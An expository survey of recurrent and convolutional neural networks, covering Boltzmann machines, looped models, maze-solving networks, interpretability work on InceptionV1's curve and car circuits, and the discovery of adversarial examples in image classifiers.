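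They also made the updates noisy. Hopfield's rule always moves to lower energy, which suits a memory because the goal is to reach the nearest stored pattern. A network that searches for the best interpretation of an input can get stuck in a mediocre one. In a Boltzmann machine, a unit therefore turns on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total/T)),

where T plays the role of temperature. With a total of 1, the unit turns on 73% of the time at T = 1 but only 52% of the time at T = 10. Starting hot and cooling slowly allows the network to escape poor states early on and settle into a good one later.

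Training compares how often two connected units are on together when the experimenter holds the visible units at a training pattern and when the network runs freely. If they are on together more often in the first condition, the weight between them goes up, and if less often, it goes down. This needs no backward pass, since each weight change depends only on the two units the weight connects.

In one test, two groups of four visible units could communicate only through two hidden units. One unit in each group was on at a time, and the network had to find a different hidden code for each of the four cases. It succeeded in all 250 runs, with a median of 110 training cycles and a maximum of 1,810. A larger version, with groups of 40 units and ten hidden units, reached 98.6% accuracy with very gradual cooling but made more errors when cooled faster. Training was very slow, as Ackley and colleagues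 acknowledged, and backpropagation soon became the usual way to train hidden units, including those in loops.

### Unrolling a loop

Backpropagation can handle a loop because we can write it out as a stack of layers, one for each step, that all use the same weights. Suppose that a recurrent layer receives a constant input x and updates its activations at each step t by the rule

h_t = ReLU(W h_{t−1} + U x + b).

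Here W holds the weights from the layer to itself, and U holds the weights from the input. Starting from h₀ = 0, three steps produce h₁, h₂ and h₃. A feedforward network with three hidden layers does the same computation if each layer also receives x and all three use the same W, U and b. To train the loop, backpropagation treats each step as a separate layer, computes a derivative for each layer's copy of a weight, and adds those derivatives together.

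A T-layer network can therefore compute anything that a loop running for T steps can, but the loop needs fewer weights. With 500 units, W contains 250,000 weights whether the loop runs for two steps or twenty, while twenty separate layers of this size would have 5 million. The number of steps also isn't fixed, so a network trained with ten steps can be run for a thousand.

### Objects with most of the picture missing

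Brains have many recurrent connections, and recognition of partly hidden objects is a natural way to study their effects. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) showed people pictures of objects from five categories with most of each picture removed. People named the right category 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible. Guessing would give 20%.

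Accuracy on these pictures fell sharply if a patch of visual noise, called a mask, followed within about a tenth of a second. Accuracy on whole objects fell only at the very shortest exposures. Neuroscientists commonly assume that a mask interrupts recurrent processing but leaves the first forward sweep through the visual system mostly intact. *Beyond core object recognition* similarly found that masking reduced accuracy only for partly covered objects.

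Tang and colleagues then tested AlexNet, a feedforward image classifier with eight layers. They trained a simple classifier on its activations for whole objects and applied it to those for partial objects. Its accuracy was well above chance but clearly below that of people when less than 40% of the object was visible. Partial pictures from different categories produced activations more like each other than like those for the same objects shown whole.

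Next, they added Hopfield-style connections among the 4,096 units of AlexNet's last hidden layer and set the new weights so that the activations for each of the 325 whole objects were a stable state. Accuracy on partial objects rose to 57%. Over up to 256 steps, the activations for a partial chair moved away from those for other partial objects and towards those for whole chairs. When the input switched to a noise mask after two steps, accuracy was only 37%.

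This fits the human results well, but the comparison somewhat favours the loop, because its weights already stored whole versions of the objects it had to complete. Training AlexNet further on the same whole objects did not help at low visibility, so familiarity alone was not enough. The experiment shows only that one loop improved one eight-layer network, and Tang and colleagues noted that they had not shown that the task is impossible without loops.

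Recordings from monkeys leave the same ambiguity. Two macaques recognised the object far better than AlexNet did in 266 out of 1,320 test pictures. Electrodes in their inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, picked up enough information to identify the object about 145 milliseconds after one of these pictures appeared, compared with about 115 milliseconds for comparison pictures that AlexNet also handled well. AlexNet's activations explained about 44% of the predictable variation in the early brain responses but less than 20% in the late ones. The extra 30 milliseconds look like the result of recurrent processing. However, feedforward networks with more than 20 layers matched the late responses better than AlexNet did, and so did a much shallower network with loops.

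### Replacing loops with depth

Two recent studies tested whether extra layers can replace feedback loops. In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) trained 23 types of network to name both items in pictures where one piece of clothing or accessory covered 50% to 75% of another. Recurrent networks did better than feedforward ones with the same number of layers, and they improved when they ran for five steps instead of two. But a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers beat most of the recurrent networks and nearly matched the best one.

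The number of weights predicted accuracy poorly. Computational depth, which Kang and colleagues define as the number of layers plus the number of recurrent steps, predicted it better, although the benefit of added depth levelled off above about eight. They also built a deep feedforward network in which some layers shared weights, as the steps of a loop do. It was slightly less accurate than the version with separate weights, so repeating the same computation did not in itself improve accuracy.

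Most of the recurrent networks recognised the hidden item better if they first had to name the item in front, an effect distinctive to this type of network. This is probably because a network that has identified a bag can attribute the missing part of the shirt behind it to the bag. Naming the hidden item first did not similarly help with the item in front, which has nothing missing. To check this explanation, the researchers interrupted a network after its first step and replaced its activations with those from a picture with the same hidden item but a different item in front. The network then recognised the hidden item less well, but its recognition of the front item hardly changed.

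Even this did not require a loop. Feedforward networks that identified the front item at an intermediate layer and the hidden item at a later layer also recognised hidden items better than networks with the opposite order. The improvement seems to come from the order of the two steps, and a loop is just a convenient way to get that order.

Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, compared 15 networks on photographs with 16 kinds of damage, including clutter, black blobs and missing pieces. Recurrent networks beat the small feedforward networks they were built from. But the loops also added weights, and recurrence had no significant effect on accuracy after controlling for the number of weights. VGG16, the best network by a wide margin, is purely feedforward and has about 110 million weights. Fifteen networks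 are too few to rule out a modest benefit from loops, but a large one should have been detectable.

Depth can mostly replace loops for recognising damaged pictures. But all these tests used a number of steps the network had been trained for, so they could not show what happens when a problem needs more steps than any in the training set.

### Running for longer than in training

Mazes make this easy to test, since larger mazes need more steps. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 squares and tested them on 13 by 13 mazes. The input is a picture of the maze, and the output marks the squares on the shortest path. An answer counts only if every pixel is right. The networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small sets of weights all over the picture, so one network can process a maze of any size.

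With 44 layers, counting each pass through the loop separately, the recurrent networks did modestly better than the feedforward ones, solving 29.7% of the larger mazes compared with 22.5%. Recurrent networks trained with 20 passes solved about half of the larger mazes, and running them for five more passes at test time, with no further training, raised this to more than 70%. A feedforward network cannot be extended this way, because each of its layers has learned to work on the output of the one before.

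The same happened with running parity, where each output bit shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Networks trained on 32-bit strings could solve more than 90% of longer strings if they ran for extra passes. They settled the early bits first, then worked down the string, much as a simple hand-written program would.

But when such networks ran for far more passes than in training, their answers often got much worse, a problem that *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) called overthinking. Small errors build up over hundreds of passes, and information about the original problem can be lost. To keep that information available, Bansal and colleagues fed the original maze back in at every pass. They also ran the network for a random number of passes without training on them, then trained it to reach the solution from the resulting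 state. This discouraged the network from learning steps that work only at a particular pass, such as the fifth.

After training on 9 by 9 mazes, the new networks reliably solved mazes of 59 by 59 and even 201 by 201. Networks trained to compute running parity on 32-bit inputs could do so on 512-bit inputs. These results are much stronger evidence that loops help than the vision experiments are, because the test problems were far larger than the training problems.

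A network that solves larger mazes than it was trained on has not necessarily learned to solve mazes in general. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested one of Bansal's trained networks on mazes that differed from the training mazes in ways other than size. With 3,000 passes, the network solved every ordinary maze they tried, up to 99 by 99. But in the training mazes, the starting square had always been a dead end with only one way out. When the start could have several exits, accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and extra passes didn't help. Accuracy also dropped steeply when the mazes contained cycles (corridors that form a loop).

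The failures on cycles suggest how the network was solving mazes. One way to solve a maze is to find every dead end, fill it in, and repeat until only the route from start to finish remains. This always works in mazes without cycles, but a circular corridor has no dead end, so it never gets filled in. The network also left circular corridors in its answers. Across 143,000 test mazes of various kinds, its output agreed with dead-end filling 98.8% of the time. Unlike the network, dead-end filling would have handled starts with several exits, so the match is only approximate.

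Bansal and colleagues had attributed their success to the activations settling to a fixed point, as in a Hopfield network. Knutson and colleagues found that the activations often didn't settle. Some kept jumping between two states, or between two loops of states, but the marked path stayed correct because the output layers filtered out this movement. Nothing guarantees that the activations settle, because these weights don't have the symmetry that Hopfield's proof requires.

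### Small loops on the ARC puzzles

A puzzle from ARC, a benchmark that François Chollet introduced in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow one rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence reported that their Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with only 27 million weights, solved about 40% of the puzzles in ARC's first version, ARC-AGI-1. The model's design, inspired by the brain, has two recurrent modules, one fast and one slow to update.

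ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found that the model scored 32% on puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private. It then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary network of similar size changed the score by only a few percentage points. An outer loop, which the original paper had emphasised less, mattered more. This loop repeatedly returns the model's current state to the input so the model can refine its answer, and a single round of refinement added 13 points.

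The analysis also found that the model depended heavily on training with the example pairs from the test puzzles. When ARC Prize trained it only on these pairs, it still scored 31% on the public test set, compared with 41% with the full training set. The model had already trained on examples of each puzzle's rule and only the final grid was new to it, so its score is weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems than it first appears.

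Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, also from 2025, dropped the hierarchy. It uses a single two-layer network with about 7 million weights, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, the two-layer version got 87% right. A four-layer version with correspondingly fewer loops used about the same total computation but got 80%. The additional weights apparently made it easier to fit the training set of only a thousand puzzles without learning the rule.

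Large language models have far exceeded these scores. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, and ARC Prize has since released a third version of the benchmark, a set of interactive games. The language models also have a kind of loop, because they write out intermediate reasoning and take that text as further input. People can at least read the text, whereas the small recursive models pass on only lists of activations.

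### Reading a network that has loops

Feedback loops seem to make a network harder to inspect, because the same unit can contribute to different computations at different steps. A label that fits at step 2 may be wrong at step 9. Researchers have still come unusually far in explaining a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

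The network has three recurrent convolutional layers and runs them three times before each move. Its training rewarded only good play, and nobody programmed it to plan ahead. Yet it solves more levels if it has to wait a few turns before its first move, which suggests it uses the time to plan.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the plan in the network's activations. For each square of the board, they trained a simple classifier to predict, from the activations at that square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. The classifiers worked well. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board, they saw routes growing from step to step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route would not work, the network often replaced it with another.

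A classifier can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations changed the network's behavior. In levels with a short route and a longer one, they altered the activations at a few squares to encode the longer route, and the network then usually took it. This is good evidence that the activations serve as a plan, because nothing else favored the longer route.

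Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues then studied the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found groups of units that each represent movement in a particular direction, with one unit for each square of the board. Certain weights extend a route by activating the unit for the next square. When two routes compete, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. Changing these activations changed the network's moves as expected. The explanation is still partial, and the network is easy to interpret in some respects. Its layers keep the layout of the board, so a plan looks like a map, and the researchers knew what a Sokoban plan should look like. The feedback loop also helped, because the same weights extend the route at every step and the researchers only had to explain them once.

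Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of different layers. A looped language model instead runs one block of layers several times for each word or word fragment it produces. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2019. According to the historical summary in *Looped World Models* (2026), a looped model called Ouro performs as well as ordinary models with two to three times as many weights.

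*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that in many looped models the activations settle into a fixed cycle, so that each layer of the repeated block does nearly the same thing on every pass. Within a single pass, the block goes through stages similar to those of a whole feedforward model. The repetition should make these models easier to inspect, since understanding one pass would explain much of the rest. It also raises the question of how much the later passes contribute.

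*From Growing to Looping* (2026) compared looped models with models that gain layers during training. Both kinds relied more on their later layers than an ordinary model did, and both showed a pattern of activity that repeated every four layers. But swapping a single layer did much more damage to a fully looped model, which ran the same four layers six times. Its computation depends more on the exact order of the steps, so researchers need to be careful when they infer what a layer does from the damage caused by changing it.

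Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, applied five inspection methods to eight looped models. They distinguish models that, like Bansal's maze networks, receive the prompt again on every pass from models that must carry it in their activations. They started from the premise that researchers still know little about whether the repeated passes make these models more capable, or whether the models stay stable when a prompt's wording changes slightly.

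## Stacked convolutional layers: from edges to objects (1980 to 2021)

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at each position in an image, much as a recurrent layer uses the same weights at each moment. This removes a weakness of the plain digit networks, in which every hidden unit has its own weight for every pixel. In those networks, a unit that has learned to respond to a short stroke in the top left corner doesn't help detect the same stroke in the bottom right. LeCun et al. (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, point out that a plain network would have to learn many near-copies of the same unit, one for each position, and would need very many training images to do it.

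### An edge filter on a patch of pixels

In a convolutional layer, the weights form a small grid called a filter. For example, a patch of 24 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (dark) to 9 (bright), might contain a vertical edge that stops before the bottom row.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
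| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The filter is three pixels wide and three high, and each of its rows is −1, 0, +1. Place it over the top left corner, multiply each pixel by the weight on top of it, and add up the products. All nine pixels are 1, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, the filter's right-hand column covers bright pixels. Each row now contributes 9 − 1 = 8, and the sum is 24. With a bias of −6 and a ReLU, the eight possible positions give

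0, 18, 18, 0

0, 10, 10, 0

The second line is weaker because the filter covers only two rows of the edge there. This grid of activations is called a feature map. In symbols, the activation at position (i, j) is

h(i, j) = ReLU(Σ w(a, b) × x(i + a, j + b) + bias),

where the sum runs over the nine places (a, b) in the filter. The weights w(a, b) don't depend on i or j, and that is all that "shared weights" means. The filter and its bias are ten numbers. A plain layer from these 24 pixels to eight units would need 200.

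If the edge moves one pixel to the right, so do the activations in the feature map. A layer normally has many filters, each producing a feature map. In the next layer, each filter has a separate small grid of weights for each of those maps, so it can combine, say, a vertical edge on the left with a horizontal edge above it.

Max pooling then makes the map coarser by keeping only the largest activation in each block. Two-by-two blocks reduce the map above to 18, 18. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the map becomes 18, 18, 0, 0 over 10, 10, 0, 0, and pooling gives 18, 0. Only one of the two pooled values stays the same, so a single round of pooling gives partial tolerance to shifts, and networks repeat it.

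A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation. Each layer widens it by (k − 1) × d pixels, where k is the width of the filter or pooling block and d is the spacing, in pixels, of neighbouring units in the layer below. Pooling in blocks of two doubles that spacing, so later filters cover more of the image with the same number of weights. The layer sizes that LeCun et al. give for their digit reader LeNet-5, which takes a 32 by 32 pixel input, result in the following receptive fields.

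| Layer | Operation | Feature maps | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 5 filters | 6 of 28 × 28 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 × 2 pooling | 6 of 14 × 14 | 5 + 1 × 1 = 6 |
| 3 | 5 × 5 filters | 16 of 10 × 10 | 6 + 4 × 2 = 14 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 pooling | 16 of 5 × 5 | 14 + 1 × 2 = 16 |
| 5 | 5 × 5 filters | 120 of 1 × 1 | 16 + 4 × 4 = 32 |

A unit in the first layer depends on 25 pixels, and a unit in the fifth depends on the whole image. The maps get smaller and more numerous across these layers, so later layers carry less detail about where things are and more about what they are.

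### From the Neocognitron to AlexNet

Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built the first network of stacked convolutional layers and described it in *Neocognitron* (1980). He based the design on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's model of the visual cortex, in which "simple" cells respond to a feature at one exact place and "complex" cells still respond if the feature moves slightly. The Neocognitron alternates layers of the two types, called S-cells and C-cells. The S-cells in a layer apply a shared filter, and each C-cell responds if at least one S-cell in a small area responds.

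A second-stage S-cell for the letter A, for example, responds only if the input has a peak at the top and two junctions lower down, in roughly the right arrangement. Each C-cell below it still responds if its own feature moves a little. The S-cell can therefore recognize a handwritten letter whose top half matches the stored pattern in one position and whose bottom half matches it slightly further left, although a comparison of whole images would fail. Pooling is designed to make a shifted pattern activate enough of the same units, which happened only by chance with a shifted square in Rosenblatt's perceptron.

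The Neocognitron learned without backpropagation or labels. After each image, the most active S-cell in each small region strengthened the connections that had activated it, and all the other cells in the same map copied the change. Fukushima presented the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, in random positions. Each digit came to activate its own single cell in the last layer, wherever it appeared and despite moderate changes in shape. With all ten digits, the training worked only if Fukushima adjusted the settings and the order of presentation very carefully, probably because 24 maps per layer were too few. The computer didn't have enough memory for more.

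Backpropagation handles shared weights much as it handles loops, by adding up the derivatives from every place a weight is used. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained a network with shared weights on digits from US postcodes. It had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 adjustable numbers, so each number was used in about 38 places on average. It got 3.4% of its test digits wrong. About half of the errors occurred because an earlier program had separated the digits badly, and another quarter were digits with the wrong label. In a few cases, the network was wrong "for no discernible reason". The paper also shows some highly stylised digits, quite unlike the training set, that the network classified correctly. It does not report how many such digits the network got wrong, so these examples don't show how reliably it handled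 them.

Nine years later, LeNet-5 misclassified 0.95% of the MNIST test images, compared with 4.7% for a plain network with 300 hidden units. A better comparison is with LeNet-1, a small convolutional network with about 2,600 adjustable numbers. The plain network had about ninety times as many, yet LeNet-1's error rate was just over a third as high (1.7%). LeNet-1 had the advantage of a built-in assumption that a stroke is the same feature wherever it appears in the image.

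LeCun et al. also found that the error was still falling as they added training images. Recognizing photographs would take far more images and computation, and the two came together in 2012. The annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, provided 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, which had five convolutional layers, three plain layers and 60 million weights. They trained it on two graphics processors. An answer counted as right if the correct category was among the network's five best guesses. The winning entry, which averaged several networks, had an error of 15.3%, while one network alone had an error of about 18%. The runner-up, which used features designed by people, had an error of 26.2%. Removing any one of AlexNet's middle convolutional layers lowered the accuracy of its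 single best guess by about two percentage points, although each of these layers holds only around 1% of the weights.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

The edges missing from 3Blue1Brown's digit network do appear in AlexNet. Most of the 96 filters in its first layer look like stripes at various angles or patches of contrasting colour when drawn as pictures. Only the first layer's filters can be read this way, because their weights apply to pixels. A weight in the fourth layer applies to a feature map in the third, so a picture of it is meaningful only to someone who already knows what that map responds to.

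Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, got round this by running the network backwards. They put a photograph through the network, chose one activation in a deep layer, and set all the others in that layer to zero. Then they worked back through the layers to the pixels. Where pooling had kept the largest value in a block, they returned it to its original position, which they had recorded on the way up. They then applied the ReLU and the same filters in reverse. The resulting image shows which parts of the photograph had produced the activation.

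They did this for the nine photographs that activated each unit most. The second layer responded mostly to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh and to printed text, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer unit had no obvious subject in common, but the projections showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

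The pictures also showed that AlexNet's first-layer filters had picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, so Zeiler and Fergus made the filters smaller and placed them closer together. The error of a single network fell from about 18% to 16.5%. The drop is decent evidence that the method shows something real about the network, though only about its first layers.

Each of these projections depends on a particular photograph. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, starts from random noise instead. The method uses backpropagation to compute how changing each pixel would affect a unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise that activation, and repeats this hundreds of times while the weights stay fixed. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had tried this in 2009. On a large network, the basic method produces images close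 to static, which activate the unit strongly but which people can't interpret. The 2017 version therefore shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly between steps, which favours patterns that survive such changes. The photographs that most activated one unit were full of baseballs, but the optimised image contained only stripes like the stitching. In this case, the method separates what activates the unit from what tends to appear nearby. However, the result depends partly on how the researchers choose to keep static out.

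*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) used such images instead of words to label hidden units. One network had several units for floppy ears, which differed in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears, and the label "floppy ear" would hide these differences. But a single photograph involves tens of thousands of activations, and even the hundreds of feature maps in a layer are too many for a person to usefully look at. The article therefore groups units that are active together, and each photograph needs its own groups.

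### Scoring units against a dictionary

People are good at seeing patterns in nine photographs, including patterns that aren't there. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the person with a score. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had marked the location of nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and materials to objects and scenes. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images, enlarged its feature map to the size of the image, and highlighted everything above that level. The score for a unit and a concept is

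overlap ÷ union,

where the overlap is the total area that is both highlighted and marked as the concept, and the union is the area that is either. The unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04.

That threshold is low. Suppose a unit's highlighted areas add up to 1,000 pixels and the cars to 2,000. If 600 pixels are in both, the score is 600 ÷ 2,400 = 0.25, and "car" seems a fair label. But the unit would also pass with only 116 shared pixels, since 116 ÷ 2,884 is just over 0.04, even though 88% of the area it highlights would then not be car.

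Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement on an AlexNet trained to recognise places. For each layer, the table gives the number of units where people agreed on a description, and how often they also accepted the automatic label for those units.

| Layer | Units | Units people could describe | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 56% |
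| 3 | 384 | 247 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 71% |

Colours and textures dominated the labels in the early layers, and objects and parts became common in the last two. This agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus saw, and nobody could steer the procedure towards a preferred result. However, the method can only assign labels from its dictionary, and it does badly on the first layer because the dictionary has no entry for "edge at 30 degrees". In a different network, its best label for one early unit was "cat", although the unit seems to respond to whiskers that point left.

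Bau and colleagues also tested whether concepts line up with individual units. They replaced the fifth layer's activations with random mixtures that contain the same information, then scored each mixture as if it were a unit. The number of different concepts fell by about 80%, so in this network at least, concepts line up with individual units far more than they would by chance. The scores don't show how a layer computes "wheel" from the layer before it.

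### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

A group led by Olah, mostly at OpenAI, spent several years reading the weights of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, the Google network that won the ImageNet contest in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the programme's main claims: features are directions in a layer's activations (often single units), weights connect them into circuits, and people can understand both. In this work, "unit" means a whole feature map, because the copies of a unit at different positions in the image all have the same weights.

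The first layer consists mostly of edge filters like the one above. That filter misses edges from bright to dark, because they give −24 and the ReLU turns that into zero. InceptionV1 has learned its edge filters in pairs with opposite signs. Units in the second layer have positive weights from both members of a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. The third layer combines edges into lines and tiny curves, and the fourth combines those into larger curves. In the fifth, ten units respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit to curves at a different angle.

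Whether these units "really" detect curves was a live question in 2020, because many researchers doubted that anything beyond the first layer had such a neat description. Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence:

1. Optimised images for these units always contain a curve, even when the procedure rewards variety. The optimisation added the curve because it raised the activation, which makes it a cause and not just a companion.
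2. The photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, and the curves separated cleanly from the rest at high activations.
3. Drawings work too. Simple computer-drawn arcs pushed one unit as far as 24 standard deviations above its average, and their colour and brightness made little difference. Straight lines and sharp corners had much weaker effects.
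4. If someone slowly rotates a photograph that activates one unit, its activation fades and the next unit in the family takes over. Together, the units cover nearly all angles.
5. The incoming weights spell out a method for detecting curves.
6. The units that receive input from the curve detectors are the ones that ought to need it, such as detectors for circles, spirals and rounded surfaces.
7. A person can write the weights by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built a small network from scratch using the method they had read from the weights. Over a range of angles and radii, its units responded to drawn curves approximately as the learned ones do.

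The weights from an earlier curve unit to a later one form a five-by-five grid. If the two units prefer the same angle, the positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative weights or zeros around it. At each point along the arc, a small piece of curve running in the right direction increases the later unit's activation. Earlier units that prefer the opposite angle have negative weights along the same arc. The whole pattern of weights turns with the preferred angle from one member of the family to the next, although nobody built this symmetry into the network.

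The hand-written weights are the most convincing item on the list, because a wrong account of the method would be unlikely to produce a working copy. The evidence from photographs is less clear-cut. The best-studied unit is active at only 11% of positions, and mostly weakly. When patches are weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves make up just 55% of the total. The researchers attributed much of the rest to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, since curves appeared when they drew what had activated the unit in those patches. That is plausible, but the check isn't fully independent, because they drew those pictures from the units in the layer below, many of which detect lines and small curves themselves.

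They also found that tiny changes in the angle or radius of a drawn curve could change the activation by several standard deviations, so a neuron can pass all seven tests for a curve detector and still respond erratically.

### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 unsurprisingly has many units for dogs. One of its circuits runs through four layers and ends in units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The circuit has one set of units for heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right, rather than just adding up fur, eyes and snout wherever they occur. Each set has positive weights to the next stage on its own side and negative weights to the other side. Both sides have positive weights to the same unit only at the end.

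Made-up numbers show what the negative weights do. Let l and r be the evidence for a head facing left and one facing right, and let the circuit compute

ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l).

A head facing left, with l = 3 and r = 0, scores 3, and so does its mirror image. A jumble of parts with l = 3 and r = 3 scores 0, whereas plain addition would give it 6, twice the score of a real dog. The real circuit is less strict, because eyes and fur also affect the final units through more direct routes that Olah and colleagues found.

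The weights also depend on position. Units that detect a head with a neck have positive weights for the head only on the side where the head should be. Where the two sides join, the positive weights for each extend from the centre in a different direction, so the snout ends up in the same place either way.

### A car the network has never seen

The car detector, further up the same network, receives its main inputs from units that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights from window units are positive in the upper part of the car detector's field and negative in the lower part, while those from wheel units are the reverse. The weights from car-body units are positive throughout and largest near the bottom.

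These signs are enough to work out roughly what happens with a new photograph. Suppose the weights for windows are +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, those for wheels are −1 at the top and +1 at the bottom, and those for the body are +0.5 at the top and +1 at the bottom. Suppose also that the bias is −2 and that any part in the picture has an activation of 2. The numbers are invented, but the signs are those of the real circuit.

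| New picture | Windows | Wheels | Body | Sum with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar car from the side | +2 | +2 | +2 | 4 | 4 |
| Same car, wheels hidden by a hedge | +2 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Same car upside down | −2 | −2 | +1 | −5 | 0 |
| Office block, windows top and bottom | +2 − 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Bicycle under a window | +2 | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A car model that didn't exist when the network was trained can still activate the car unit, because its windows, wheels and body activate the units below and are in the usual places. An unfamiliar wheel activates the wheel units in a similar way, because it is a new arrangement of curves, which are themselves arrangements of edges. Edges vary far less than whole cars, so very little is new at the bottom of the stack.

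The bicycle gets the same score as the half-hidden car, much as the three-by-three bar network accepted a plus sign. The real unit has many more inputs, and later layers may well tell such cases apart, but no step checks whether the parts belong to one object. The weights also explain only how this network responds to a new car, not why training produced units for wheels instead of, say, units for particular training photographs.

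### How much of InceptionV1 this covers

In *Thread*, the introduction to the project, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) wrote that InceptionV1 has around 10,000 units, which seemed few enough for a group to study. The team sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families, spending only a few minutes on many of them. They expected the ten curve units to take a week, but these took months.

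The researchers readily acknowledge that sorting units into families depends on judgement, and they call some of the families categories of convenience. One unit in the sixth layer looked like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles, until someone noticed that the photographs that activated it showed the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. It could be classified as a curve unit or a cup unit, and the weights don't determine which. Every unit also has many small incoming weights from other units, which the circuit diagrams omit on the assumption that they don't matter much.

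The choice of network also helped. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used InceptionV1 because its units seemed unusually meaningful, though nobody knew why. Curve detectors also appear in AlexNet and several other image networks, but Olah and colleagues describe their evidence for similarities between networks as anecdotal and limited to a few simple features.

Units in later layers are harder to describe. Already in the fifth layer, many are too complicated to describe as shapes but not yet specific to any object. Some later units respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and the fronts of cars. In the layer after the car detector, the car feature seemed to spread into units that mainly respond to dogs. The weights between such units are harder to interpret than a weight from "wheel" to "car". If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them stands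 for 25 possible connections at once.

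## Unfamiliar images that get the wrong answer (2013 to 2026)

InceptionV1's car detector works on an unfamiliar car because the parts of the car are familiar. But a network can misclassify a new image even when it looks almost identical to one the network classifies correctly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that people could hardly tell the two versions apart. AlexNet classified the new versions as ostriches.

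To find such a change r for an image x, they minimised

c × |r| + loss(x + r, "ostrich"),

where the loss measures how far the network's answer is from "ostrich" and c sets how much the size of the change counts. They used backpropagation to adjust the pixels, as in feature visualization. Over 64 examples, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. Szegedy and colleagues called the results adversarial examples, and they could make one from every image they tried.

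Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet a network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

The changes also partly carried over to other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set and made adversarial digits for the first. The second network got 5.9% of these digits wrong. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, it got 43% wrong, compared with 2.7% for digits with random noise of the same size. So the weakness isn't just an accident of one training run, although much of it is specific to the network under attack.

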